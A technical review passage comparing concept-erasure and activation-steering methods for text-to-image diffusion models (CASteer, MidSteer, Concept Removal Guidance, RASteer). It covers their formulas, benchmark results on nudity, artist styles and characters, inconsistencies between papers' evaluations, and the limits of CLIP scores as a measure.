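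They also tested how steering away from nudity affects ordinary pictures by generating images from captions in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The unsteered model had an FID of 14.04. The fixed rule worsened it to 55.34 at α = 2, while the projection rule gave 13.28. The fixed rule therefore degraded ordinary pictures at a strength that barely affected Snoopy, though the two measurements concern different concepts.

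This is good evidence against using one fixed strength α everywhere, but it doesn't show that each patch needs its own. Activations can differ in size between layers, so an α of 2 could be too much in one layer and negligible in another. Gaintseva and colleagues report only α = 1 and α = 2 for the fixed rule. A stronger baseline would set α for each layer according to the typical projection there. Comparing against that baseline would show how much of the improvement comes from adapting to individual patches.

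Adding clipping to the fixed rule hardly reduced the damage at α = 2, where FID was 55.21. This suggests that most of the damage came from patches with a positive projection. Many of these projections may be small, in which case a fixed subtraction removes far more than the patch contained.

They then varied β on three models: Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDXL and SANA, a newer diffusion transformer that still has cross-attention layers. They again computed FID on images generated from COCO captions. To measure nudity, they counted the exposed body parts that NudeNet, an automatic detector, found in images generated from the I2P prompts. The steering did not use NudeNet, so these counts are an independent check.

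| β | FID, SD 1.4 | FID, SDXL | Nudity, SDXL | Nudity, SDXL, clipped | Nudity, SANA | Nudity, SANA, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 14.04 | 13.29 | 282 | 282 | 91 | 91 |
| 1 | 13.87 | 13.34 | 86 | 89 | 20 | 17 |
| 2 | 13.28 | 13.56 | 27 | 26 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 28.65 | 13.43 | 16 | 13 | 16 | 2 |
| 4 | 51.05 | 13.49 | 20 | 10 | 21 | 2 |

The FID columns without a label are for the unclipped rule. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, image quality stays acceptable until β = 2 and then deteriorates quickly. Clipping slows the deterioration, but FID still reaches 36.54 at β = 4. FID barely changes on SDXL and SANA, possibly because ordinary pictures have almost no projection on the nudity direction in these two models, so even four times the projection is a small change. If so, the safe range for β depends on how well the direction separates the concept from everything else, and a value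 that works on one model may not work on another.

The nudity counts support the worry about unclipped steering. On SANA, the count without clipping falls to 9 at β = 2 and then rises to 21 at β = 4, while the count with clipping stays at 2. Gaintseva and colleagues suspect that patches with a negative projection acquire nudity when the rule makes that projection positive, as happens to (−1, 4) in the example. The counts are small, so the rise from 16 to 20 on SDXL may be chance, but the difference between 21 and 2 on SANA is hard to explain that way.

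Clipping can matter at β = 2 as well. For inappropriate content in general, the Q16 detector flagged 46.1% of SANA's images without steering, 40.1% with unclipped steering and 30.5% with clipping. For hate, unclipped steering left the rate almost unchanged (48.1% before and 48.5% after), while clipping reduced it to 35.0%. These tests used the same averaged vector for every category, which matches none of them exactly, so many patches may have had a negative projection for reasons unrelated to hate. Clipping did slightly worse for Snoopy on Stable Diffusion 1.4, scoring 48.5 compared with 45.8 for unclipped steering (lower is better).

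Steering fewer layers also weakens the intervention. When Gaintseva and colleagues steered only the last 36 cross-attention layers of SDXL, GPT-4o no longer recognised any image as Van Gogh's style, just as when they steered every layer, and images in other styles changed less. But the Snoopy score fell only to 57.2, compared with 48.7 when they steered every layer. Steering the late layers seems to be enough to remove texture and brushwork but not a character.

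### Folding the projection into the weights

As mentioned earlier, a developer can build the projection into a layer's last matrix, W. The same works for the unclipped rule at any β:

W′ = (I − β·v·vᵀ)·W

For example, let W have rows (1, 1) and (0, 2), and let the input be (1, 2). The layer's output is (3, 4). With v = (1, 0) and β = 2, the first row of W′ is (−1, −1) and the second is unchanged, so the output becomes (−3, 4). This is the same reflection as before, without a separate steering step. CASteer's printed formula for W′ again omits β, so it describes a projection rather than the reflection used in the experiments.

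Folding needs a single vector per layer that works at every denoising step. SDXL and SANA meet this condition because their vectors come from distilled models that run in one step. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a different vector for each step, so no single W′ could apply them all. Folding also rules out clipping, because max(v·h, 0) depends on the sign of each patch's projection, which no fixed matrix can reproduce. If the layer adds a constant vector b after the multiplication, b needs the same transformation. CASteer's formula assumes there is no such vector.

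Developers therefore have to choose between folding and clipping. Folding probably saves little computing time, because one dot product per patch takes much less computation than multiplying by W. Its practical advantage is that the edited model runs in any software that runs the original. On SANA, clipping made a large difference, so giving it up for this convenience could make the results much worse.

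### MidSteer and the best affine map

Projection at β = 1 sets the component along v to zero, but patches without the concept don't necessarily have a component of zero. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, treat the choice of rule as an optimisation problem and take the usual distribution of activations into account. They consider affine maps, f(h) = A·h + b, and start from LEACE, an earlier result by Belrose and colleagues. LEACE finds the map that solves

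minimise E‖f(h) − h‖² subject to Cov(f(h), C) = 0

where C is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't. With zero covariance, a linear predictor can no longer infer the concept from the activation. The first part keeps the average change as small as possible.

Their first theorem connects LEACE with ordinary steering by showing that projection at β = 1 is the optimal map when the entries of h are uncorrelated and each has mean 0 and variance 1. Real activations rarely meet these conditions. Projection still brings the covariance with C to zero, because the covariance of h with C points along v, but it may change the activations more than necessary.

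For a single concept, the LEACE solution simplifies to

f(h) = h − m(h)·c, with m(h) = cᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

Here c is the covariance of h with C, μ is the mean activation and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The map still subtracts along the concept direction, but it now measures the amount by comparing the patch with the mean and allowing for correlations between the entries.

Suppose again that v = (1, 0), and that the two entries have means of 1 and 3, variances of 2 and 1, and a covariance of 1. When the second entry is 4, the first is 2 on average. LEACE changes both (3, 4) and (−1, 4) to (2, 4), while projection changes both to (0, 4). LEACE thus replaces the concept component with its expected value given the rest of the activation. A patch at (2, 4) is closer to what the later layers normally receive than one at (0, 4).

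Gaintseva and colleagues use β differently in MidSteer than in CASteer. In MidSteer, they call β = 1 erasure and β = 2 switching, because β = 2 is a reflection, which replaces the concept with its opposite. A reflection does not erase the concept in the linear sense, since a linear detector could still find it by looking for the opposite sign. Yet in CASteer's tests on SDXL, nudity detections fell from 86 at β = 1 to 27 at β = 2. Making a concept unpredictable from activations is evidently a different goal from keeping it out of the image. β = 2 may have worked better because the direction captures only part of the concept, or because patches without nudity normally have a projection well below zero.

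MidSteer itself is meant for replacing one concept with another in one direction only. It requires the covariance of f(h) with the old concept to equal the original covariance of h with the new one. For a single pair, the map becomes

f(h) = h + m(h)·(c₂ − c₁)

where c₁ belongs to the old concept, c₂ belongs to the new one and m(h) measures the old one. The map takes out "horse" and puts in a corresponding amount of "motorcycle". Setting c₂ to zero gives LEACE again, so erasure is a special case. The preparation takes 50,000 samples to estimate Σ once per model, which took under 15 minutes for SANA, and about a minute per concept pair after that. Because the map is affine, it folds into the weights.

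On SDXL, all the methods turned horses into motorcycles about equally well. They differed on prompts that asked for a motorcycle, where the CLIP score for "motorcycle" was 70.7 without steering. The score fell to 52.9 with reflection, which drew horses instead, and to 53.3 with a switching version of LEACE, but stayed at 70.7 with MidSteer. The unsteered motorcycle images scored 51.8 for "horse", so a score of around 50 can mean that the concept is absent. CASteer's 45.8 for Snoopy therefore looks like thorough removal.

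The comparison isn't quite fair to CASteer, however. It uses the unclipped reflection, which swaps the two concepts by design, and omits the CASteer paper's clipped switching rule, which is intended to change only one concept into the other.

The results for changing violence into peace on SDXL are more mixed than the MidSteer paper's summary suggests. At strength 5, MidSteer reduced the violence score from 99.6 to 6.0, while ordinary steering reduced it to 20.8. The paper credits MidSteer with the highest peace score and associates ordinary steering with larger distortions, but its table gives ordinary steering the higher peace score (96.5 against 94.0) and MidSteer the higher FID (134.6 against 122.2). MidSteer's results at strength 3 are more convincing, because both its violence score (12.5 against 20.8) and its FID (101.5 against 122.2) were lower than those of ordinary steering at strength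 5.

### Measuring the concept in the noise prediction

CASteer and MidSteer read the amount of a concept from activations inside the network. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, estimate it from the network's noise predictions, so their method needs neither a stored direction nor cross-attention layers. They start from negative prompting in the form

ε̃ = ε(p) − λ·Δ, with Δ = ε(n) − ε(∅)

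where p is the user's prompt and n describes the unwanted concept. A fixed λ has the same weakness as a fixed α. It distorts pictures that never contained the concept, and it can be too weak for prompts designed to produce it.

Their estimate starts from the log-probability that an image shows n. By Bayes' rule, this depends on how much more likely the image is under n than without a prompt. A diffusion model can approximate that ratio from distances between its predictions:

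presence ≈ ‖ε(p) − ε(∅)‖² − ‖ε(p) − ε(n)‖²

The value is high when the user's prompt leads to nearly the same prediction as the unwanted text, even if the prompt never mentions the concept. The full score also includes the estimated clean image at the current step and the average evidence from earlier steps. A parameter k sets the weight of the current estimate.

If the score is below a threshold τ, the sampler leaves the prediction alone. Otherwise it makes the smallest change that brings the score down to τ. This change has a closed form:

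ε* = ε(p) − ω·Δ, with ω = (presence − τ) / (k·‖Δ‖²)

Suppose ε(∅) = (0, 0), ε(n) = (2, 0) and ε(p) = (1.5, 1). The squared distances from ε(p) to ε(∅) and ε(n) are 3.25 and 1.25, so the presence is their difference, 2. With a threshold of 0 and no evidence from earlier steps, the corrected prediction is (1, 1), which is equally far from the unprompted and the unwanted prediction. Choi and colleagues multiply ω by a factor λ₀ above 1 because this worked better in practice. With λ₀ = 2, the corrected prediction would be (0.5, 1).

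Concept Removal Guidance is close to CASteer's clipped rule. At β = 1, clipping also makes the smallest change that satisfies a limit (a projection of at most zero). Raising β above 1 has the same role as raising λ₀. But CASteer sets the strength separately for each patch, while Concept Removal Guidance computes one ω for the whole image at each step, so a small unwanted object in a large, harmless scene might produce a weak signal.

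An earlier method, Dynamic Negative Guidance by Koulischer and colleagues, also adapts the strength but uses the odds p/(1 − p) of the unwanted concept. The odds are 9 at a probability of 0.9 and 99 at 0.99, so when the probability is near 1, a small error in it causes a large change in strength. Choi and colleagues also found that for free-form text, the estimated probability rarely came close to 1, so the guidance was too weak unless they raised a temperature setting.

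Concept Removal Guidance was tested on nudity removal in Stable Diffusion 1.4 with prompts written to get around safety measures. An attack counted as successful if NudeNet flagged the image. On the P4D set of prompts, 85.4% of attacks succeeded without protection, 33.8% with a fixed negative prompt, 22.5% with Dynamic Negative Guidance and 2.6% with Concept Removal Guidance. Concept Removal Guidance also kept ordinary pictures closer to the unsteered model's, with an FID of 36.05 compared with 51.74 for the fixed negative prompt. These FIDs measure the distance from the unsteered model's images on 1,000 samples, so they aren't comparable with CASteer's values of around 13. On Stable Diffusion 3, which CASteer can't steer without changes, Concept Removal Guidance reduced successful P4D attacks from 67.5% to 6.0%.

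Concept Removal Guidance's advantage over Dynamic Negative Guidance depends partly on the temperature setting. When the temperature was raised from the 1.5 used in the main comparison to 2.0, the share of attacks that succeeded against Dynamic Negative Guidance fell to 12.6% on P4D and 7.9% on another set, MMA-Diff. Concept Removal Guidance had 16.4% on MMA-Diff. The higher temperature also made ordinary images somewhat worse. Violence was harder for every method to remove, and between 25% and 30% of attacks still succeeded against Concept Removal Guidance.

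The choice of judge also affects how complete the removal looks. When Choi and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style, GPT-4o still recognised it in 10% of the relevant images, but thirty human participants recognised it in 25.9%. The human figure was still lower than the 37.6% for a fixed negative prompt.

Concept Removal Guidance needs a third noise prediction at every step, on top of the two for classifier-free guidance, and someone still has to write a negative prompt that covers the concept. Choi and colleagues didn't compare the method with CASteer, so it is unclear whether measuring the concept in activations or in noise predictions works better.

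The two approaches could also be partly combined. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses noise predictions but applies the correction only within a masked region, which gives it some of CASteer's selectivity. It steers towards a safe alternative as well as away from the harmful concept. A single alternative for a category as broad as "unsafe" could make the results too uniform, so the method divides the category into smaller families and gives each its own alternative.

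## Whether a concept direction holds on prompts it was not learned from

A developer learns a concept direction from a few dozen or a few hundred prompt pairs, but users then type prompts the developer didn't anticipate. The direction has to work both when a new prompt names the concept and when it leads to the concept without naming it, and it should not affect related concepts. Being able to reuse the direction on another model would also save work. A direction can pass one of these tests and fail the others, so a single erasure score isn't enough to judge how well it generalises.

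Gaintseva and colleagues report CASteer results on all four. Unless noted otherwise, the CASteer figures below are for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with β = 2 and clipping.

### New wording

To test the Snoopy direction on sentences unlike the prompt pairs it was learned from, Gaintseva and colleagues put Snoopy's name into 80 sentence templates from CLIP, such as "an origami Snoopy" and "a photo of a cool Snoopy", and generated ten images from each. The CLIP score for "Snoopy" on these 800 images fell from 78.5 to 48.5. People who looked at samples of the images largely agreed with CLIP, which is an imperfect judge of erasure. They still found Snoopy in 3.3% of CASteer's images, compared with 44.4% of SPM's and none of Receler's. SPM trains a small adapter for each concept, and Receler also trains small add-on modules.

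The experiment that varied the number of prompt pairs used the same 800 test prompts, so its finding that little changes beyond about 50 pairs also holds for new wording, at least for Snoopy.

Snoopy is an easy case, though, because every test prompt still contains his name, and the text encoder probably produces a similar vector for that word whichever template surrounds it. A concept with many synonyms is harder. The nudity direction comes from prompts that end in the word "nudity", which few users would type, and the Snoopy test doesn't show how well that direction works on prompts that use other words for nudity.

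Directions learned for artistic styles also worked on new prompts. The direction for Van Gogh comes from prompt pairs like "mud turtle, Van Gogh style" and "mud turtle". On a separate set of prompts, GPT-4o recognised his style in 95% of the images without steering and 25% with it. For Kelly McKernan, a contemporary artist, the rate fell from 80% to 5%. All the percentages are multiples of 5, which suggests about 20 images per artist, so small differences between methods on this test mean little.

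### Prompts that imply the concept

Stable Diffusion draws Mickey Mouse for the prompt "a mouse from Disneyland", which doesn't name him. In Gaintseva and colleagues' sample images, a direction learned from prompts that name Mickey removed him for this prompt too, while SPM and a fine-tuning method called DoCo often failed to. The paper shows similar results for "a yellow Pokemon" and "a picture of Iron Man actor".

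A follow-up user study used images from the Disneyland prompt and from "A Walt Disney's most popular character". Participants saw one image from CASteer and one from SPM, and either chose the one with less of Mickey or answered that both had removed him completely. In 185 judgements, they chose CASteer 156 times, SPM 4 times and "both" 25 times. This is strong evidence that CASteer does better than SPM on such prompts, but it doesn't give a success rate, because participants could choose CASteer's image even if Mickey was still partly visible, and they had no option to say that both methods had failed.

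A likely reason for CASteer's advantage is that it measures the concept in the cross-attention output, where "mouse" and "Disneyland" together may produce something close to "Mickey". Gaintseva and colleagues didn't test this directly, but they could by mapping the projection on the Mickey direction for the Disneyland prompt, as they did for the Snoopy direction on prompts that name Snoopy.

The I2P prompts provide a much larger test of the same kind. NudeNet counted 646 exposed body parts in the unsteered images, 7 after steering with clipping, and 12 after steering without it. Steering with clipping removed all 342 detections of feet, bellies and armpits, which were more than half of the original total. The seven that remained were all explicit: four female breasts, two buttocks and one case of male genitalia. The prompts came from ordinary users of image generators, although Gaintseva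 and colleagues call them adversarial, so the result is evidence about implied concepts and not about resistance to attack. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) describes existing erasure methods as vulnerable to prompts written deliberately to restore an erased concept.

CASteer did less well on the broader I2P categories, where it steers with one average of several directions. The table gives the percentage of images that the Q16 detector, used together with NudeNet, flagged as inappropriate:

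| Category | Unsteered | CASteer | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 44.2 | 29.0 | 28.6 |
| Harassment | 37.5 | 25.6 | 21.7 |
| Violence | 46.3 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| Self-harm | 47.9 | 26.2 | 24.8 |
| Sexual | 60.2 | 20.7 | 29.4 |
| Shocking | 59.5 | 34.0 | 34.8 |
| Illegal activity | 40.0 | 17.6 | 21.3 |
| Overall | 48.9 | 25.6 | 27.0 |

Sexual content fell by about two thirds and illegal activity by more than half, but hate and harassment fell by only about a third. CASteer has the best overall figure in the paper, mostly because of its result on sexual content. Receler did better on hate, harassment, violence and self-harm, and Safe Latent Diffusion did better still on hate, at 22.5%. One plausible explanation is that nudity looks similar across pictures, while hate has no typical appearance for a direction to capture.

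The fall in illegal activity is hard to interpret because the paper gives two different lists of what went into the average. One has eleven terms, including "blood" and "suicide", but none about illegal activity. The other has seven category names, including "illegal activity". This category had the second-largest relative fall, which would be impressive generalisation if the first list is correct, since the category would have had no prompts of its own, but unsurprising if the second is correct.

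Mansi and colleagues also point out that some harmful content combines harmless concepts, as "child drinking beer" combines "child" and "beer". Subtracting the direction for either word would spoil harmless pictures. A direction learned from prompts with and without the whole phrase would probably contain part of the direction for each word, so it might not avoid the problem.

### Damage to related concepts

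Gaintseva and colleagues tested whether erasing Snoopy affects other subjects by generating 800 images for each of five retained concepts, with and without steering. They measured the FID between the two sets, so a higher value means steering changed the images more.

| | CASteer | SPM | DoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score for Snoopy (lower is better) | 48.5 | 60.9 | 49.1 |
| FID, Mickey | 89.6 | 22.1 | 31.1 |
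| FID, SpongeBob | 81.4 | 21.4 | 21.6 |
| FID, Pikachu | 34.4 | 12.4 | 14.5 |
| FID, dog | 31.8 | 9.0 | 10.1 |
| FID, legislator | 37.1 | 5.5 | 5.6 |

CASteer changed Mickey and SpongeBob most, as expected if the Snoopy direction includes cartoon drawing in general. But it also changed the legislators, who have no obvious similarity to Snoopy, far more than the other two methods did. The characters usually remained recognisable, and Mickey's CLIP score fell only from 74.7 to 70.4 and Pikachu's by 1 point. People still noticed the difference. In 176 rankings of how much of Mickey was left, SPM averaged 1.05, CASteer 2.22 and Receler 2.73, where 1 is best.

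On this table alone, DoCo looks clearly better than CASteer, since it removes Snoopy almost as well and changes everything else much less. However, DoCo often failed on the Disneyland prompt, and on the I2P prompts NudeNet found 906 exposed body parts in its images, more than it found in the unsteered model's. There seems to be a trade-off between catching prompts that only imply the concept and leaving unrelated pictures alone. A method tied closely to the concept's name has little effect on either, while a direction that acts on any patch with a positive projection catches more of the implied cases but also changes more unrelated pictures.

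Erasing several concepts together does more damage to images of other concepts. When Gaintseva and colleagues removed nudity and Snoopy together, both disappeared about as thoroughly as when removed separately, but the FID rose from 37.1 to 74.8 for legislators and from 81.4 to 111.7 for SpongeBob. The damage would probably be much larger with a long list of concepts, though the paper tests only pairs.

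### RASteer's correction

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) show this damage in *RASteer*. Steering a model away from Sonic, the video-game hedgehog, along an uncorrected concept direction made prompts for Snoopy produce an ordinary dog.

The clipped rule also often acts on the wrong activations. It changes a patch whenever the patch's projection on the direction is positive, which was true of 65% of the activations from retained concepts. It missed the 21% of activations from the target concept that had no positive projection. Raising the threshold above zero reduces the unwanted changes but makes the rule miss more of the target.

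The 65% is less serious than it sounds, because half of an unrelated concept's projections would be positive by chance if they were scattered evenly around zero. The rule also subtracts in proportion to the projection, so many of these activations may hardly change. Some of the 21% that the rule misses may come from background patches, where missing them does no harm. Still, these percentages are high enough that the sign of the projection is a poor test of whether a patch contains the concept.

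RASteer corrects the direction before using it. The developer first computes a concept direction for each retained concept, in the same way as for the target. A singular value decomposition turns these into a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space. The method then finds p, the part of the target direction f that lies in this space, and removes a fraction λ of it:

d = (f − λ·p) / ‖f − λ·p‖, with λ = 1 − ‖p‖²

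The squared length ‖p‖² is the overlap between the target and the retained concepts, ranging from 0 if they share nothing to 1 if the target direction lies entirely in the retained space. The corrected direction d replaces f in CASteer's clipped rule. Each layer and denoising step has its own overlap and therefore its own λ.

Suppose the target direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the only retained direction is (1, 0). The shared part p is (0.6, 0), so the overlap is 0.36 and λ is 0.64. Removing 64% of the shared part leaves (0.216, 0.8), and dividing by its length, 0.83, gives d = (0.26, 0.97). Removing all of the shared part would give d = (0, 1).

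The effect at β = 2 on one activation that contains only the retained concept, (5, 0), and one that lies exactly along the target direction, (3, 4), is as follows:

| Direction | Retained (5, 0) becomes | Target (3, 4) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Original, (0.6, 0.8) | (1.4, −4.8) | (−3, −4) |
| Shared part fully removed, (0, 1) | (5, 0) | (3, −4) |
| RASteer, (0.26, 0.97) | (4.3, −2.5) | (0.6, −5.0) |

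The original direction badly distorts the retained activation, although that activation contains none of the part specific to the target. Full removal leaves the retained activation untouched, but the target activation then keeps its whole shared component of 3, which was enough to keep Snoopy recognisable in Wu and colleagues' images. RASteer's direction is a compromise that shrinks the change to the retained activation from 6 to 2.6 and still removes most of the target's shared component.

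In this formula, λ falls as the overlap rises. With an overlap of 0.81, RASteer removes only 19% of the shared part, which lowers the cosine between the steering direction and the retained space only from 0.90 to 0.86. The retained concepts that most resemble the target therefore get the least protection. Wu and colleagues chose this formula because removing more would leave too little of the target direction to steer with, and they list high overlap among the method's limitations.

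In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, RASteer both erased and preserved concepts better than CASteer. When Snoopy was erased, the share of his images that CLIP still classified as Snoopy fell from 98.3% to 35.0% with CASteer and 10.8% with RASteer. The FID for Mickey, where lower is better, was 180 with CASteer and 82 with RASteer. The correction that protects Mickey may also help remove Snoopy by separating Snoopy's activations more cleanly from those of other characters, so that the clipped rule misses fewer of Snoopy's.

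On the I2P prompts, NudeNet found 612 exposed body parts without steering, 24 with CASteer and 13 with RASteer. The difference between CASteer and RASteer is too small to mean much, since RASteer's count fell to 4 when Wu and colleagues raised β from 2 to 3, and rose to 16 at β = 4.

The results for retained characters are also limited because the test cases, Mickey, SpongeBob and Pikachu, were the same concepts that RASteer was set to protect. A user may ask for any of thousands of characters that nobody listed. Ordinary COCO captions are a better test, and on these RASteer improved only modestly on CASteer. LPIPS, which measures how different two images look, fell from 0.351 to 0.304, and FID against the unsteered images fell only from 17.84 to 17.47. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that RASteer may still degrade concepts that the retained set represents poorly.

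On Stable Diffusion 2.1, RASteer removed Van Gogh's style more thoroughly than CASteer, but it also changed the styles of Picasso, Rembrandt and Hokusai slightly more. CLIP recognised Hokusai's style in 91.7% of the images with RASteer and 96.7% with CASteer. These larger changes may be partly due to a higher steering strength, since Wu and colleagues ran RASteer at β = 3 on this model.

### Directions used on other models

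A concept direction fits another model only if the corresponding layers have the same size. CASteer tests transfer only between closely related models. Directions learned from the distilled versions of SDXL and SANA worked well on the original models for specific concepts. Snoopy's CLIP score fell from 74.3 to 48.6 on SDXL and from 79.7 to 48.2 on SANA, close to the result on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the directions came from the same model. The transferred directions also produced the large falls in nudity on SDXL and SANA.

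Gaintseva and colleagues also applied directions computed on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to version 1.5. Nudity detections fell from 485 to 9, and Snoopy's score fell from 77 to 50. The average direction for inappropriate content was less successful. It reduced the overall share of flagged images from 47.6% to 35.4%, compared with 48.9% to 25.6% on version 1.4. For hate, the rate fell from 38.1% to 32.5% with clipping and didn't fall without it. The averaged direction matched each category only loosely, so a small mismatch between the two models may be enough to weaken it. But the paper has no results for directions computed on version 1.5, so the weaker performance could also be due to that model.

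Success on several models doesn't mean that a direction found in one architecture has any use in another. Wu and colleagues tested RASteer on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and SDXL, but they computed new directions for each. Li, Wang and colleagues also built separate vectors for each model they tested. Their NudeNet score fell from 0.739 to 0.220 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and from 0.359 to 0.023 on Flux.1. These results support the general idea that concepts correspond to directions in many architectures, but moving a direction from one architecture to another would require some way of translating between their activations.

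### Disagreement between test pipelines

Wu and colleagues' re-run of CASteer is a useful outside check, although they have a competing method to promote. Both papers used Stable Diffusion 1.4, the I2P prompts and NudeNet, so their counts of exposed body parts should be similar. For most methods they are:

| Method | Gaintseva and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 646 | 612 |
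| ESD-x | 312 | 274 |
| UCE | 182 | 130 |
| ESD-u | 121 | 113 |
| MACE | 109 | 100 |
| RECE | 66 | 83 |
| CASteer | 7 | 24 |
| SAeUron | 18 | 372 |

The first five methods in the table edit or fine-tune the model's weights, and their counts differ by less than a third between the two papers. CASteer's count more than triples but is still the lowest among the methods both papers tested. A fall from 612 to 24 is still a 96% reduction, so the claim that CASteer removes most implied nudity holds.

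SAeUron, the method based on sparse autoencoders, did almost as well as CASteer in Gaintseva and colleagues' results, but in Wu and colleagues' results only SPM did worse, with 608 detections. Neither paper explains the difference. Gaintseva and colleagues counted NudeNet detections above a confidence of 0.6, while Wu and colleagues give no threshold. But a different threshold is unlikely to be the main cause, because it would also have changed the counts for the unsteered model and the other methods.

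The cause more likely lies in how each group obtained its SAeUron result. Wu and colleagues ran the official code or released weights of every baseline with default settings. Gaintseva and colleagues don't say whether they ran SAeUron themselves or copied the figure. SAeUron's users must choose which features to suppress and how strongly, so default settings may suit it badly. Mansi and colleagues describe steering methods in general as very sensitive to such parameters, but as background, not as a measurement of SAeUron.

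Wu and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. When they used SAeUron to erase Van Gogh's style, CLIP still recognised it in 98.8% of the images, and the images for Van Gogh changed only slightly more than those for the retained painters (an FID of 112, compared with 89 to 100). Suppressing the wrong features, or the right ones too weakly, would produce this pattern, but a method that doesn't work well on this task would too. We can't tell which explanation is right from the published numbers.

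The measurements of damage also differ, but more consistently. After erasing Snoopy, Wu and colleagues report FIDs for Mickey, SpongeBob and Pikachu that are 1.6 to 2 times as high as those Gaintseva and colleagues report, for both SPM and CASteer. This may be because FID tends to be higher on smaller samples. Gaintseva and colleagues used 800 images per concept, while Wu and colleagues' percentages are all consistent with 240. The absolute values are therefore not comparable, but in both papers CASteer changes the retained characters several times as much as SPM does.

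The reported effects of UCE on ordinary pictures are harder to reconcile. Gaintseva and colleagues report an FID of 14.07 from real photographs, almost the same as the unsteered model's 14.04. Wu and colleagues compared UCE's images with the unsteered model's and got 72.02, the highest value in their table. The different comparisons can't fully explain this gap, because the square root of FID behaves like an ordinary distance. Two sets of images that are each about 3.75 from the same photographs can be at most 7.5 apart, which corresponds to an FID of about 56. The two groups' images or samples must have differed in some other way.

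Comparing methods across papers is therefore risky even when the benchmark and detector have the same names. A direct test for SAeUron would run it once with its default settings and once with the settings from its own paper, then score both sets of images at the same NudeNet threshold.

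## What CLIP similarity measures and where the score is wrong

Some of the erasure results above depend on CLIP. Gaintseva and colleagues used its score to measure how much of Snoopy was left in a picture, and Wu and colleagues used it to sort pictures by character and painter. CLIP usually recognises the main object in a picture, but it is much less reliable at judging how objects relate to each other, how many there are and which are missing. These errors occur even on ordinary pictures that nobody has altered to raise or lower the score.

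### Why scores for different prompts are not on one scale

CLIP gives a photograph of a dog and the text "a dog" quite different vectors. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Mind the Gap* that CLIP's image vectors lie in one region of the shared space and its text vectors in another. This gap exists before training, because two untrained encoders already map their inputs to different regions, and training doesn't close it. CLIP's loss depends only on differences between cosines, so training doesn't require matching pairs to lie close together.

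The gap helps explain why good matches have cosines of only about 0.3. It also makes scores hard to compare. Let m be the average image vector and n the average text vector. The unit vector of any image is then m + a, where a is the difference between this image and the average, and the unit vector of any text is n + b. Their cosine is

(m + a)·(n + b) = m·n + m·b + n·a + a·b

The term m·n is the same for every pair. The term m·b depends only on the text, so a text that lies close to the average image scores higher with every image. Likewise, n·a depends only on the image, so some images score higher with every text. Only a·b depends on how well the image fits the text.

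Training limits these offsets but does not remove them. When the loss compares one image with many captions, a caption with a large offset scores too high with images it doesn't describe, which raises the loss. The loss also compares each caption with many images, but there the caption's offset is the same in every cosine and cancels. Neither comparison sets the cosine that a correct match should reach.

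Scores for unsteered images differ a great deal between concepts. Gaintseva and colleagues generated 800 images of each of six concepts on three models and scored them against the concept's name:

| Concept | SD 1.4 | SDXL | SANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy | 78.5 | 74.3 | 79.7 |
| Mickey | 74.7 | 73.1 | 76.1 |
| SpongeBob | 74.1 | 75.1 | 79.0 |
| Pikachu | 74.7 | 72.7 | 74.0 |
| Dog | 65.2 | 66.3 | 68.1 |
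| Legislator | 61.0 | 60.8 | 60.5 |

Images of legislators get CLIP scores 14 to 19 points lower than images of Snoopy, although every prompt names its subject. The characters score higher than dogs and legislators on all three generators, so the difference probably comes from CLIP rather than from one generator drawing legislators poorly. One plausible reason is that Snoopy looks much the same in every picture, while a legislator looks like many other people in suits.

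A fixed threshold therefore works differently for each concept. If a developer rejected every image that scored above 65 for an unwanted concept, the filter would catch the average picture of Snoopy but miss the average picture of a legislator. A threshold of 60 would catch both, but would barely catch the legislator. A threshold of 50 would also reject some images that don't contain the concept, since unsteered pictures of motorcycles scored 51.8 for "horse" in the MidSteer experiments.

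The developer can remove the text's offset by scoring the same text on many unrelated pictures and subtracting the average. That average is m·n + m·b, so the subtraction leaves n·a + a·b. Scores for different texts are still not on a common scale, because a·b may vary more for a distinctive character than for a vague word. To correct for this, the developer can also score pictures that certainly show the concept, then express any other score as a fraction of the distance from the unrelated pictures' average to the score of these pictures.

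### Word order, attributes and counting

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known test of word order. It has 400 examples, each with two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "the tree is in the shopping cart" and "the shopping cart is in the tree". A model passes the text test if it scores the right caption higher for each photograph, the image test if it scores the right photograph higher for each caption, and the group test if it passes both.

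| Percentage passed | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| CLIP | 30.8 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| Random scores | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |

Random scores pass the text test a quarter of the time because two independent guesses must both be right. The group test requires both correct pairings to score higher than both wrong ones, which happens by chance one time in six.

CLIP's image result is much worse than chance, which can happen when one photograph scores higher whatever the caption. Suppose the photograph of the tree in the cart scores 0.31 with its own caption and 0.30 with the other, while the photograph of the cart in the tree scores 0.28 with its own caption and 0.27 with the other. CLIP then picks the right caption for both photographs, but it picks the photograph of the tree in the cart for both captions. The image's own offset, n·a, would produce this pattern.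 In an extreme case, Thrush and colleagues found that CLIP never passed the image test on examples whose two photographs came from the same series.

The image test matters more than the text test for image generation, because a developer who uses CLIP to choose between two pictures for one prompt relies on the same comparison as the image test.

CLIP did well on the 26 examples where the swap changed what the words themselves mean, as in "presenting the watch" and "watching the present". It passed the text test on 80.8% of them, slightly more often than people did. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because the two captions describe different things. When the swap changed only a relation between the same things, CLIP passed 22.8% of the time.

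Winoground also tests abilities other than word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the examples needed complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual or almost ungrammatical captions. These examples may explain part of CLIP's low score.

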